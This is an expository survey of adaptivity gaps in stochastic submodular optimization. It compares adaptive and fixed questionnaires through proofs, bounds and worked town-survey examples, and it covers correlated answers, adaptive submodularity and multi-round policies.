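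Gupta and colleagues consider questions whose answers are either "active", like a successful call, or "inactive". They follow the tree along the branch where every answer is inactive until it meets its first active answer, $e$, and compare what the two questionnaires have obtained by then. The tree has only $e$, worth $f(e)$. The fixed list has asked the same questions, but any of their answers may be active, so it has a random set $R$ of active answers. Gupta and colleagues prove that the expected value of $R$ is at least half that of $e$. To continue the comparison from equal positions, they also give the tree the answers in $R$. The tree's total is then at most $f(R)+f(e)$, whose average is at most three times that of $f(R)$. Repeating the argument on the rest of the tree gives a gap of at most 3. Their earlier work proved only bounds that grow with the logarithm of the number of questions,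 and only for narrower classes of objective.

Bradac and colleagues reduced the 3 to 2 by comparing the tree and the list after every single question, and they allowed more than two possible answers. Write $f(A)$ for the value of a set $A$ of answers, with $f(\emptyset)=0$, and $f_A(B)=f(A\cup B)-f(A)$ for what $B$ adds to $A$. Let $\text{tree}(T,f)$ be the expected value of the decision tree $T$, and let $\text{walk}(T,f)$ be that of the fixed list produced by the random walk. The claim is that

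$$\text{walk}(T,f)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\text{tree}(T,f).$$

If the tree has only one question, both sides ask it and the claim is obvious. For a longer tree, let $I$ be the answer that determines the branch and $R$ the real answer that the fixed list receives. Both are answers to the same first question, drawn independently from the same distribution. The two questionnaires continue in the same subtree $T_I$, so

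$$\text{tree}(T,f)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(I)+\text{tree}(T_I,f_I)\big],\qquad \text{walk}(T,f)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(R)+\text{walk}(T_I,f_R)\big].$$

The proof then takes three steps.

1. Give the tree the answer $R$ as a present. By monotonicity this can't lower its value. The two answers together are worth at most $f(I)+f(R)$, and since $I$ and $R$ have the same distribution, the expected value of this sum is $2\,\mathbb{E}[f(R)]$. So $\text{tree}(T,f)\le\mathbb{E}[2f(R)+\text{tree}(T_I,f_{\{I,R\}})]$.
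2. Make the fixed list treat $I$ as already known, without receiving any value for it. By submodularity its later answers can then only add less. So $\text{walk}(T,f)\ge\mathbb{E}[f(R)+\text{walk}(T_I,f_{\{I,R\}})]$.
3. Both sides now face the same shorter tree with the same objective. If the claim holds for shorter trees, then $\text{walk}(T_I,f_{\{I,R\}})\ge\tfrac12\,\text{tree}(T_I,f_{\{I,R\}})$. Putting this into step 2 and comparing with step 1 gives the claim for $T$.

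On each question, the fixed list therefore loses at most half of what the tree obtains, and comparing the two after every question avoids the extra loss that raised the factor from 2 to 3. The argument needs independence so that $R$ is a fresh draw from the same distribution as $I$ and neither affects the answers further down the tree.

The random walk isn't always the best fixed list. For the phone calls, it covers each service with probability 0.526, while the even plan does so with probability 0.651. Showing that the true gap under prefix-closed rules was 2, rather than something nearer 1.58, therefore required an example in which no other list does better than the random walk.

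### An example that approaches 2

Bradac and colleagues found one. In survey terms, an interviewer has an endless series of topics, numbered from 0. Each question has a probability $\varepsilon$ of producing a useful answer. Topic $k$ is worth $(1-\varepsilon)^k$ if at least one answer on it is useful, and further useful answers add nothing. The interviewer may ask any number of questions on a topic, but cannot return to earlier topics. After $j$ questions on topic $k$, the next topic is $k+j$.

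Suppose a fixed plan asks $j$ questions on topic 0. It earns $1-(1-\varepsilon)^j$ from that topic and then arrives at topic $j$. From there the series looks just as it did at the start, except that every value is multiplied by $(1-\varepsilon)^j$. The best fixed value $B$ therefore satisfies

$$B=\sup_{j\ge1}\big\{1-(1-\varepsilon)^j+(1-\varepsilon)^jB\big\},$$

which gives $B=1$. It makes no difference how long the plan stays on each topic. One question per topic earns $\varepsilon+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2+\cdots=1$, and staying on topic 0 for ever also earns 1.

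The adaptive interviewer leaves a topic as soon as it has produced a useful answer. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{j-1}\varepsilon$ this happens at question $j$, so the adaptive value $A$ satisfies

$$A=\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}(1-\varepsilon)^{j-1}\varepsilon\,\big(1+(1-\varepsilon)^jA\big)=1+\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2-\varepsilon}\,A,$$

and hence $A=2-\varepsilon$. The ratio is 1.9 if one question in ten is useful and 1.99 if one in a hundred is. Bradac and colleagues also give a finite version, in which the series breaks off once the remaining topics are worth very little, and its ratio still tends to 2. The bound of 2 is therefore exact for prefix-closed constraints, even when every question has only two possible answers.

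Both papers also mention a 2015 result by Hellerstein, Kletenik and Lin that the gap is at most $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest probability of any outcome. If every question is as likely to get a "yes" as a "no", this bound is 2. For the phone calls it is 10, far above the true figure. The bound was useful for evenly balanced questions when the best general result was 3 or worse. But any question with an uncertain answer has at least one answer with a probability of 1/2 or less, so $1/\tau$ is never below 2, and the bound no longer improves on $e/(e-1)$ or on 2 for the problems discussed here.

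### Objectives that can fall

All these results assume that an extra answer never lowers the objective's value. Without this assumption, two results for submodular objectives and independent answers seem to contradict each other. Asadpour and colleagues show that the gap can be arbitrarily large, while Gupta and colleagues prove that it is at most 40 for any prefix-closed constraint.

Asadpour and colleagues give an example in which the cost of every question is subtracted from the value. Suppose the town needs an account of just one service, worth 1. Each call succeeds with probability $p$ and costs $c=-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, whether it succeeds or not. With $p=1/10$ the cost is 0.0948, so a fixed plan with one call is worth $0.1-0.0948=0.0052$. A second call would add only 0.09 to the chance of success, which is less than its cost, so the best fixed plan makes a single call. The adaptive policy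 is to keep calling until one call succeeds. With enough residents to call, this takes ten calls on average and earns $1-0.948=0.052$, ten times as much as the fixed plan. In general the ratio approaches $1/p$, which grows without limit as $p$ shrinks.

In the model of Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, the objective subtracts nothing for asking questions. A rule limits which sequences of questions are permitted, and at the end the questioner may keep any subset of the active answers. Adding an answer can lower the objective by spoiling others, as when a report has too many accounts in it, but the questioner doesn't have to include them all. Gupta and colleagues also require that the objective never be negative, whereas in the example above the town's objective is $-0.19$ after two failed calls.

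Changing the example to fit their model shows how much the right to discard matters. Suppose the town pays $c$ only for each successful account it keeps. A fixed plan can now phone everybody on the list, keep one success and drop the others. It earns almost $1-c\approx 0.905$, exactly as much as the adaptive policy with the same list of residents, so the gap is 1. The sign of the objective matters too, because a ratio is uninformative when the values are close to zero. With 50 residents to call, adding a constant of $50c$ would make every outcome non-negative and shrink the ratio from 10 to about 1.01. The two results are therefore compatible. Asadpour and colleagues left open how large the gap can be when the objective is non-negative but the questioner can't discard anything.

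In the example with costs, all the calls are alike, so the adaptive policy only decides when to stop. A fixed order that could also stop at the first success, as the cost form of the gap allows, would do equally well. A survey that counts respondents' time as a cost can therefore have a huge gap that disappears once a fixed questionnaire is allowed to end early.

The figure of 40 is probably far from the true value, and Gupta and colleagues say that they didn't try to optimise it. The step-by-step comparison fails because the choice of which answers to keep can be left until the end of the tree. They replace this choice with a coin toss for each active answer, which by an earlier result on submodular functions preserves at least a quarter of the value of the best subset. Two further comparisons lose factors of 2 and 5, giving a total of $4\times2\times5=40$.

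### Objectives without diminishing returns

The gap can be large even when the answers are independent. Consider a decision tree with ten levels and 1,023 yes/no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Each answer leads to one of two questions on the next level. The questioner may ask ten questions and scores 1 if they include every question on the path set by the answers, and 0 otherwise. An adaptive policy follows the path and always scores 1. A fixed list of ten questions can contain only one complete path, so it scores 1 with probability at most $1/512$. Knowing one answer doesn't help predict the others, but it determines which questions are worth asking. Gupta and colleagues mention a monotone objective for which the gap is exponential in the number of questions, even when the only constraint is a budget.

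Several classes of objective lie between this extreme and the submodular ones. One involves choosing compatible items. Suppose the town is organising shared lifts, and each question asks whether two particular residents would travel together. The value is the largest number of pairs the town can form at once. This objective isn't submodular. If only Ben and Cara are willing to travel together, learning that Ann and Ben are willing too adds nothing, because Ben can be in only one pair. But if Cara and Dan are also willing, the same answer raises the number of pairs from one to two.

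When the town adds a pair to an existing arrangement, it has to break up at most two others. More generally, in a *$k$-extendible system*, adding an item to a permitted selection requires removing at most $k$ others. Bradac and colleagues prove that when every item counts equally, the worst-case gap for such systems is between $k$ and $2k$ under prefix-closed constraints, so for the shared lifts, where $k=2$, it is at most 4. If items have different weights, their upper bound is of order $k\log k$. The proof compares the tree with a greedy selection, which loses a factor of $k$, and then uses the random walk as before, which loses another factor of 2.

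Their lower bound again uses a tree of questions, with $k$ levels and $k^4$ branches at every node. Each branch is active with probability $1/k^3$. The value is the largest number of active branches found on any one path from top to bottom, and the questioner may ask only about branches that touch a single such path. With $k=10$, an adaptive questioner can examine 10,000 branches at the first level, almost certainly find an active one, follow it down and repeat at the next level, for a total of nearly 10. With a fixed plan, the questioner must choose the path in advance, so the expected value is at most $10/1000=0.01$ from that path plus at most 1 from the branches beside it.

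Another class is closer to what a survey of opinions might measure. Suppose the town is comparing $W$ plans, each answer gives non-negative points to some of them, and the value of the survey is the total of the plan with the most points. This maximum of $W$ sums is a monotone *XOS function* of width $W$. With a single plan there is no gap, because each question's expected worth doesn't depend on the other answers. With $W$ plans the gap is at most $W$, which can be shown by finding the best fixed list for each plan and taking the best of those lists. Gupta and colleagues improve this bound to order $\log W$ for all prefix-closed constraints.

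The argument separates questions that can give some plan a large number of points from all the others. If the large ones account for most of the adaptive value, the questioner can focus on finding just one of them, and the problem becomes submodular. If the others account for most of it, each plan's total on a random path through the tree stays close to its expected value, so a fixed list that follows such a path does nearly as well as the tree. The logarithm comes from requiring the totals of all $W$ plans to stay close to their expected values at once.

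A bound that grows with $W$ is almost unavoidable. If the tree of questions has $k$ branches at every node and each is active with probability $1/k$, the adaptive policy has an expected value of at least $(1-1/e)k$, or about 6.3 for $k=10$, while the fixed plan has at most 2. In this family $W$ is proportional to the number of questions $n$, and the ratio is of order $\log n/\log\log n$. If a plain budget of $k^2$ questions replaces the rule about paths, the gap is still at least of order $\log n/(\log\log n)^2$. For submodular objectives, by contrast, the gap under a budget is at most 1.58 however many questions there are. Submodular objectives are also XOS functions, but writing them in this form can take an exponential number of sums, so the bound in terms of $W$ is of little use for them.

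Gupta and colleagues conjectured that the gap grows no faster than a power of $\log n$ for every *subadditive* objective, where two sets of answers together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. Monotone norms of numerical answers are an important subadditive case. They never fall when an answer rises, and they double when all answers double. A norm can be a maximum of infinitely many sums, so a bound in $\log W$ may not limit its gap at all. An upper bound of order $\log^2 n$ for monotone norms appeared in 2025, and a nearly matching lower bound followed in 2026. For a bank of 1,000 questions, the square of the natural logarithm is about 48 before any constant factor, so the upper bound is little help in planning a survey of ordinary size.

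## What changes when one answer predicts another?

The bounds of $e/(e-1)$ and 2 apply when no answer helps predict another. Preference surveys rarely satisfy this condition, because all of a respondent's answers come from the same preferences.

### Independent answers within each type

Suppose half the town's residents care mostly about culture and the other half mostly about transport. The town asks whether the library should open on Sundays and whether the museum should stay open later. Residents who care about culture say "yes" to each question with probability 0.9, and the others with probability 0.1. Among residents of the same type, the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to the other.

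| Respondent type | Library: yes | Museum: yes | Yes to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Transport | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| All residents | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

Within each type, the two answers are independent, so the chance of two "yes" answers is the product of the separate chances. Across all residents, that product is 0.25, but the actual chance of two "yes" answers is 0.41. Someone who says "yes" about the library probably cares about culture, so the chance that they also say "yes" about the museum rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

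Answers like these are *conditionally independent*, meaning they are independent once the type is known, but not before. Knowing the type would let a questioner treat the answers as independent, but it would also remove most of the reason for asking the questions.

With two types, the chance of two "yes" answers differs from the product by

$$q(1-q)(a_1-b_1)(a_2-b_2),$$

where $q$ is the share of the first type, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the chances that the first and second types say "yes" to question $i$. This is zero only if both types are equally likely to say "yes" to one of the questions, and such a question can't help to tell them apart. So any two useful yes/no questions about two types have correlated answers.

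There are exceptions with more types. If the four projects are equally popular, "Transport or culture?" and "Is your first choice either buses or the library?" have independent answers, and both questions are useful. These two questions closed the gap in the town's first survey.

When answers are correlated, the proof of the $e/(e-1)$ bound fails at its first step, which multiplies the probability of asking a question by the overall probability of a "yes". Suppose the town asks about the museum only after a "yes" about the library. It asks about the museum half the time, so this step would give a probability of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for asking and hearing "yes", but the actual probability is 0.41.

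Conditional independence is still useful for choosing a fixed list. Golovin and Krause cite a result that the expected information gain of a fixed set is monotone and submodular when the observations are conditionally independent given the unknown quantity. To see why, let $T$ be the type, $A_S$ the answers to the questions in $S$, and $H$ the entropy. Adding question $q$ to the list gains

$$H(A_q\mid A_S)-H(A_q\mid T).$$

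The first term never rises as $S$ grows, because more answers never increase uncertainty about the next one on average. The second term doesn't depend on $S$. Greedy selection therefore finds a fixed list that gives at least 63% as much information as the best one.

This doesn't limit what adapting can add. In the bus pass survey, a resident's price limit determines every answer, so the answers are conditionally independent, yet the ratio for bits grew without bound. The question about £40 yields 0.81 bits if the town asks it first, but 1 bit after a resident has said "no" to £80. Information gain in this survey is submodular for fixed lists but not adaptive submodular.

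### A filter question

Many questionnaires open with a *filter question*, whose answer determines which follow-up question applies. Asadpour and colleagues use a problem of this form to show that their bound can fail without independence.

Suppose the town runs 20 services and each resident has complained about exactly one of them, with each service equally likely. The town can ask "Which service did you complain about?" and can also ask a detailed follow-up question about each service. A follow-up produces a useful account, worth 1, only if the resident complained about that service. The town may ask each resident two questions.

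An adaptive questioner asks the filter question and then the right follow-up, so it always scores 1. On a fixed list, each follow-up has a 1 in 20 chance of being the right one, so two follow-ups score 0.1 on average. A list with the filter question and one follow-up averages only 0.05, because the town has to choose the follow-up before it hears the answer to the filter. The adaptive score is 10 times the best fixed score, and with $n$ services the ratio is $n/2$. Asadpour and colleagues state the gap as at least $n/2$ because they also give the filter answer a small value of its own.

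The value of a list is the sum of the values of its questions, so the gap arises entirely from correlation between answers. Before any answer, the follow-up about the night bus has an expected gain of 1/20. If the resident names the night bus in the filter question, the gain rises to 1. This rise violates adaptive submodularity, which requires that a question's expected gain never increase as answers come in.

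The random walk through the decision tree also fails here. If it draws "night bus" as its simulated answer, the resident gets the filter question and the follow-up about the night bus, whatever they really say. The simulated and real answers agree one time in 20, so the walk scores 0.05 instead of the guaranteed half of the adaptive value.

Adaptivity still helps when the filter is unreliable. If residents name the right service only half the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the others, the adaptive questioner scores 0.5, which is five times the fixed score. A larger budget narrows the gap more. With $k$ questions the fixed list scores $k/20$, so with a reliable filter the ratio falls to 5 for four questions and to 2 for ten. The gap would disappear if the town only wanted to know which service each resident had complained about, because the filter question alone would answer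 that.

A greedy adaptive policy would miss this entire gain, as it can in the town's first survey. The filter question adds no value by itself, so the policy asks a follow-up instead, and if that fails, it asks another. It scores 0.1, the same as the fixed list.

The better policy is easy to spot in this example, but Golovin and Krause prove that good policies can be hard to compute in general. Without adaptive submodularity, any efficient algorithm can fall short of the best adaptive value by a factor of nearly $n$, where $n$ is the number of possible questions. This holds even if the objective simply adds up the values of the questions for each respondent. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse to its second level, which is a standard conjecture in complexity theory. So even when the adaptivity gap is large, there may be no efficient way to obtain the gain.

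Correlation can also produce a large gap in the cost form. *Stochastic Function Certification with Correlations* (2026) describes a problem with about $\sqrt n$ blocks of $\sqrt n$ yes/no questions, in which all questions in a block have the same answer. Each block is a "yes" with probability $\log n/\sqrt n$. The adaptive questioner asks one question per block until the answer is "yes", then asks the rest of that block and is finished. For $n=10{,}000$ this takes at most about 200 questions, unless every block is a "no", which has a probability below 1 in 10,000. A fixed order needs on the order of $n/\log n$ questions, so the gap is at least of order $\sqrt n/\log n$.

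### Does adaptive submodularity restore a constant bound?

Adaptive submodularity rules out filter questions, but Golovin and Krause left open whether it guarantees a constant gap under a budget. They had large gaps for the cost form but no lower bound for the value form.

The bag problem of Esfandiari and colleagues, whose ratio grows without limit, shows that no constant bound holds. In survey terms, the bags are $k$ associations with $n=2^k-1$ members in all, and the town can hold $k$ interviews, each of which reveals the full membership of one association. (The bag sizes printed in the paper don't add up, but the argument works with sizes of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $2^{k-1}$.)

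An adaptive questioner hears from all $k$ associations. Suppose instead that the town chooses $b$ residents at once. At most a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the residents belong to associations outside the largest $\ell$, so the chance that the batch includes any of them is at most $b\cdot2^{-\ell}$. For $\ell=2\log_2 b$ this chance is at most $1/b$, so the batch reaches at most $2\log_2 b$ associations, except in rare cases that add at most $b\cdot\frac1b=1$ to the average. Esfandiari and colleagues use a looser bound of $\log^2 b+1$, which is enough for their theorem.

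A fixed questionnaire is a single batch with $b=k$. By symmetry it doesn't matter which $k$ residents the town picks, so one can calculate the fixed value directly:

| Associations and interviews $k$ | Residents $n$ | Adaptive | Fixed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 100 | about $10^{30}$ | 100 | 7.0 | 14.3 |

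With only 15 residents the ratio is already 1.62, slightly above the limit of 1.58 for independent answers.

Esfandiari and colleagues proved that no policy with fewer than order $\log n$ rounds can guarantee a constant fraction of the best adaptive value for every adaptive submodular objective. A fixed questionnaire has one round, so its gap in the value form is unbounded over this class. But the gap isn't necessarily of order $\log n$. In the bag problem it grows like $\log n/\log\log n$, so it takes about a million residents to reach 4.3. Some adaptive submodular objectives don't have a large gap, such as the probability ruled out in the bus pass survey.

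The gap looks much larger when measured against the number of questions. Under adaptive submodularity, asking a question later in a policy gains no more on average than asking it at the start. A policy with $k$ questions is therefore worth at most $k$ times the best single question, so the gap is at most $k$. The bag problem comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit.

Adaptive submodularity fails to keep the gap small because it only limits how answers can *raise* the value of other questions. Answers may still lower the value of some questions more than others. One interview can make interviews with half the remaining residents useless to the town, and a fixed list can't skip them. In the phone call example, where the answers were independent, a successful call made only the other calls about the same service useless, and the town knew in advance which calls those were.

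Ghuge and colleagues note that covering problems are adaptive submodular when outcomes are independent but not, in general, when they are correlated. Earlier work that they cite restores this property in the correlated case by using a different objective function, which can sometimes be done. The guarantees for greedy adaptive policies then apply, but a fixed list can still do badly, as the bag problem shows.

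### Overlap and unlocking

The filter question and the bag problem show two separate ways a fixed list can do worse than an adaptive one. In *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, Fujii and Sakaue give a bound with one factor for each. We assume an empty list is worth 0 and the expected gain of a question is never negative.

The *supermodularity ratio* $\beta_k$ measures how much the questions on a fixed list overlap. It compares the value of a list with the sum of what its questions are worth separately:

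$$\beta_k=\min_{|S|\le k}\frac{F(S)}{\sum_{q\in S}F(\{q\})}.$$

It lies between $1/k$ and 1, and equals 1 if the questions never overlap. The *adaptive submodularity ratio* $\gamma_k$ measures how far answers can unlock value in later questions. It compares what a policy's questions would be worth if the questioner asked each of them first with what the policy really earns:

$$\gamma_k=\min_{\pi}\frac{\sum_q \Pr(\pi\text{ asks }q)\,F(\{q\})}{f_{\text{avg}}(\pi)}.$$

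The minimum is over policies with at most $k$ questions. Fujii and Sakaue define the ratio more generally, for any set of answers already received, but their bound on the gap needs only the case where no answers have been received. If the objective is adaptive submodular, then $\gamma_k=1$.

They define the adaptivity gap as the best fixed value divided by the best adaptive value, the inverse of the ratio in the value form above. Their lower bound of $\beta_k\gamma_k$ therefore becomes an upper bound:

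$$\frac{\max_\pi f_{\text{avg}}(\pi)}{\max_{|S|\le k}F(S)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\beta_k\gamma_k}.$$

To see why, take the best adaptive policy. By the definition of $\gamma_k$, its value is at most $1/\gamma_k$ times the sum of its questions' separate values, each weighted by the probability that the policy asks it. These probabilities add up to at most $k$, so the weighted sum is at most the sum of the $k$ highest separate values. By the definition of $\beta_k$, that sum is at most $1/\beta_k$ times the value of a fixed list of those $k$ questions.

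The town's first survey makes a good test case. Count only the gain over a blind guess, which is right a quarter of the time. Each of the three questions is worth 1/4 alone and any two are worth 1/2 together, so $\beta_2=1$. The tree asks everyone "Transport or culture?" and asks half the residents each of the other questions. If the town asked each of these questions first, they would earn

$$\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12\right)\times\tfrac14=\tfrac12,$$

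while the tree really gains 3/4. No other policy with two questions gives a lower ratio, so $\gamma_2=\tfrac23$ and the bound is 1.5. The actual ratio of gains is $\tfrac34\div\tfrac12=1.5$, so the bound is exact. (The earlier figure of 4/3 included the blind guess in both values.)

| Example | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Bound | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, gain over guessing | 1 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
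| Filter question, 20 services | 1 | 1/20 | 20 | 10 |
| Bag problem, ten bags | 0.37 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 phone calls, independent answers | 0.10 | 1 | 10 | 1.35 |

The loss comes entirely from unlocking in the filter question and entirely from overlap in the bag problem. The bound in the last row is far too high because $\beta$ is a minimum over all lists, including one with 100 calls about the same service. The proof needs only one list of the $k$ questions with the highest separate values. All the calls have equal separate values, so the even plan is such a list, and using it lowers the bound to $10/6.51\approx1.54$.

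Fujii and Sakaue's own application is advertising. A seller chooses $k$ adverts and, in the adaptive version, sees which customers each one reached before choosing the next. In one of their models, at most one advert can reach each customer. If an advert misses a customer, the other adverts become more likely to reach that customer, so the objective isn't adaptive submodular. Yet $\beta_k=1$ and $\gamma_k\ge\frac{k+1}{2k}$, which keeps the gap below 2 for every $k$. An advert can't reveal much about a customer unless it had a good chance of reaching them, so this model has no equivalent of a filter question. Fujii and Sakaue show that $\gamma$ can be arbitrarily small if influence can pass from one person to another.

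Even in the simpler model, the bound may overstate the benefit of adapting. Suppose exactly one of three adverts will reach a particular customer, with equal chances. A policy that tries them in turn until one works always uses the first, uses the second with probability 2/3 and uses the third with probability 1/3. Each advert has a value of 1/3 on its own, so $\gamma_3=\tfrac23$ and the bound is 1.5. But a fixed list of all three also reaches the customer every time, so the true ratio is 1.

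### A check on the next question

A survey designer can check whether a fixed list may do worse than an adaptive one by asking whether an answer changes which question is best to ask next or only how much is left to learn. Suppose the town adds a question about a theatre grant to the library and museum questions. It is less accurate than the other two because residents who care about culture say "yes" with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.2. Whether a resident answers "yes" or "no" to the library question, the expected information from the museum question falls from 0.53 bits to 0.21, and that from the theatre question falls from 0.28 to 0.10. The answers are strongly correlated, but the museum question is the better choice either way, so a fixed list of the library and museum questions does as well as choosing the second question after seeing the first answer.

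Esfandiari and colleagues define a ratio that puts a number on this check. They call it the *information gap*, although a value of 1 means that there is no loss. Let $\Psi$ be the answers to the questions chosen so far, which the questioner hasn't yet seen. Then

$$\text{information gap}=\frac{\max_q\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(q\mid\Psi)]}{\mathbb{E}[\max_q\,\Delta(q\mid\Psi)]}.$$

The ratio is the expected gain from the best next question chosen without seeing the answers, divided by the expected gain from the best next question chosen after seeing them. After the opening question or interview, the ratio is 1 for the library, museum and theatre survey, 2/3 for the bag problem, 1/2 for the town's first survey and 1/20 for the filter question.

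To apply the check, a designer needs a model of the respondent types, perhaps fitted to a pilot survey. For each opening question and each answer to it, the designer calculates the expected gain of every remaining question, then compares the best next question across answers. The designer should try every opening question, including those that seem to have little value by themselves, because trying only the one with the largest immediate gain would miss the filter question.

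The check covers only the next question, so a ratio below 1 doesn't prove that the whole questionnaire has a large gap. In the phone call example, suppose the town has made one call about each of the ten services. The next call gains 0.09 on average if the town doesn't know which earlier calls succeeded and 0.10 if it does. The ratio is 0.9, but the gap for the whole plan can't exceed 1.58 because the answers are independent.

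If different answers lead to different winners, the number of winners also matters. When there are only two or three, the designer can put all of them on the list and ask everyone. The filter question has 20 winners, one for each service, so a fixed list would need all 20 follow-ups to be sure of including the right one.

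## How many extra questions does a fixed questionnaire need, and do a few rounds suffice?

A fixed survey that must include the right one of 20 follow-ups has to be long, so the natural measure is the number of questions it takes. In the *stochastic submodular cover* problem, each question has a cost, and the questioner keeps asking until the objective reaches a target, trying to keep the average total cost as low as possible. The objective $f$ is monotone and submodular with whole-number values, and the target $Q$ is the highest value it can take. As in the cost form of the gap, a fixed questionnaire is an order that the questioner follows until $f$ reaches $Q$.

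### The cost of the last item

In the earlier example of phone calls about ten services, each call has a 1 in 10 chance of producing a usable account. This time the town has an unlimited supply of residents and keeps phoning until it has an account of every service. The same adaptive policy takes 100 calls on average, while the best fixed order, which cycles through the ten services, takes about 279. The ratio is 2.8, compared with 1.35 when the town had a limit of 100 calls.

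The ratio can be far larger in *stochastic set cover*, where each item covers a random part of a set of $n$ elements and the goal is to cover them all. Goemans and Vondrák showed in 2006 that the best fixed order can require on the order of $n$ times as many items as the best adaptive policy, even when the items' outcomes are independent.

A short interview shows how a gap of this size arises. Suppose the interviewer needs one resident's opinion of each of 20 services. An open question about local services gets opinions on all but one, and the resident is equally likely to leave out any of the 20. A specific question about a service always gets an opinion on it. An adaptive interviewer needs only two questions, the open one and the specific one about the missing service. A fixed order can also start with the open question, but the specific questions must then follow in a set sequence. It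 takes 10.5 of them on average to reach the missing service, for a total of 11.5 questions. The ratio is 5.75, and with $n$ services it is $(n+3)/4$.

The answers here are independent, because the specific questions always succeed. The bounds of 1.58 and 2 from the value form therefore apply if the interviewer has a budget instead of a target. With two questions, a fixed list of the open question and one specific question collects 19.05 opinions on average, against 20 for the adaptive interviewer, a ratio of 1.05. The fixed list loses only about 5% of the value under a budget, but an interviewer with a target has to keep asking until the missing opinion turns up, which takes 9.5 extra questions. Agarwal and colleagues began their work on rounds from this contrast between budgets and targets.

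The gap is much smaller if the questioner can repeat an item and get a fresh outcome each time. Vondrák (2005), in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorial and Stochastic Optimization*, reports that a fixed policy then needs at most on the order of $\log n$ times as many questions as the best adaptive policy. In the interview example, if any resident's opinion will do, the town can ask one resident after another the open question. A second resident leaves out the same service only one time in 20, so the town finishes after 2.05 questions on average. A fixed plan is therefore much safer for a survey that collects opinions from a population than for an interview that has to learn all of one person's opinions.

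### What each extra round buys

In each round of an *$r$-round* policy for this problem, the questioner orders all the remaining questions and asks them in that order until the round's stopping rule is met. The answers so far then determine the order for the next round.

For independent answers, Agarwal and colleagues give an $r$-round algorithm for every $r\ge1$ whose expected cost is at most

$$O\big(Q^{1/r}\cdot\log Q\cdot\log(mC)\big)$$

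times that of the best adaptive policy. Here $m$ is the number of questions, $C$ is the highest cost of any question, and $O(\cdot)$ leaves out a constant factor. Ghuge and colleagues removed the dependence on $m$ and $C$, which leaves

$$O\big(Q^{1/r}\cdot\log Q\big).$$

With one round, this means the gap for set cover is at most order $n\log n$. Goemans and Vondrák had proved an upper bound of order $n^2$ and left the true size open.

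Agarwal and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For every $r$ there are set cover problems in which any $r$-round policy, however much computing it uses, costs at least $\Omega(Q^{1/r}/r^3)$ times the adaptive optimum, where $\Omega(\cdot)$ again leaves out a constant. For $Q=1{,}024$ the main terms are:

| Rounds $r$ | Leading factor $Q^{1/r}$ | Upper bound $Q^{1/r}\log_2 Q$ | Lower bound $Q^{1/r}/r^3$ |
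|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 32 | 320 | 4 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 101 | 0.4 |
| 10 ($=\log_2 Q$) | 2 | 20 | 0.002 |

The table omits large constant factors. Multiplying out the constants in the proof by Ghuge and colleagues gives a factor of about 33,000, so the upper bound shows how fast the worst case improves with more rounds but not how many questions a real survey would need. From three rounds on, the lower bound is below 1 for this $Q$, which is uninformative because no policy needs fewer questions on average than the best adaptive one.

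The second round brings by far the largest improvement. With $\log Q$ rounds, the cost is within a factor of order $\log Q$ of the optimum, and unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee better, even with unlimited rounds. In the problems behind the lower bound, the best adaptive policy needs only $r+1$ rounds, so adding one round to the $r$ allowed can remove the whole penalty for limiting rounds.

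### One round of the algorithm

The algorithm of Ghuge and colleagues builds each round greedily. The phone calls, with $Q=10$ and two rounds, can serve as an example.

1. **Set a threshold for the round.** Let $\delta=Q^{-1/r}$. The round will end when the value exceeds $\tau=(1-\delta)Q$. In the example $\delta=0.316$ and $\tau=6.84$, so the first round ends when the town has accounts of seven services.
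2. **Put the questions in order before asking any.** The next question on the list is always the one with the highest score,
$$\text{score}(q)=\frac{1}{c_q}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(A)\le\tau\}\cdot\frac{f(A\cup\{a_q\})-f(A)}{Q-f(A)}\right].$$
Here $c_q$ is the cost of the question, $a_q$ its random answer, and $A$ the random answers to the questions already on the list. The score is the expected share of the remaining target that the question would supply, per unit of cost. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ leaves out cases in which the round would already be over. For the phone calls, the score is highest for the service with the fewest calls on the list, so the order cycles through all ten.
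3. **Ask the questions in that order** until the value exceeds $\tau$. During the round, the answers affect only when to stop.
4. **Start again with what is missing.** The algorithm keeps the real answers $R$, measures further answers by what they add to $R$, and runs the same steps with one round fewer and the target $Q-f(R)$.

With two rounds, the first takes about 104 phone calls and leaves three services without an account. The second cycles through those three and takes about 53 more, for a total of about 157. With three rounds, the algorithm ends the first round after six services, the second after three of the remaining four, and the third after the last one, for a total of about 132 calls. The single fixed order needs 279 calls, and full adaptivity needs 100.

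If the exact scores are unavailable, the algorithm can estimate them by simulating answers. Ghuge and colleagues show that their bound holds even if the algorithm picks a question whose score is only within a constant factor of the best.

The exponent $1/r$ comes from the choice of $\delta$. Ghuge and colleagues prove that a round needs at most on the order of $\frac1\delta\ln\frac1\delta$ times as many questions as the best adaptive policy uses to reach the *whole* target. With $\delta=Q^{-1/r}$, this factor is $Q^{1/r}\cdot\frac{\ln Q}{r}$, so the factor for all $r$ rounds is $Q^{1/r}\ln Q$.

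This bound on a single round is also useful by itself when the town only needs to pass 90% of the target, because then $\delta=0.1$ and the factor does not depend on $Q$. In the interview with 20 services, someone who needs only 19 opinions can stop after the open question.

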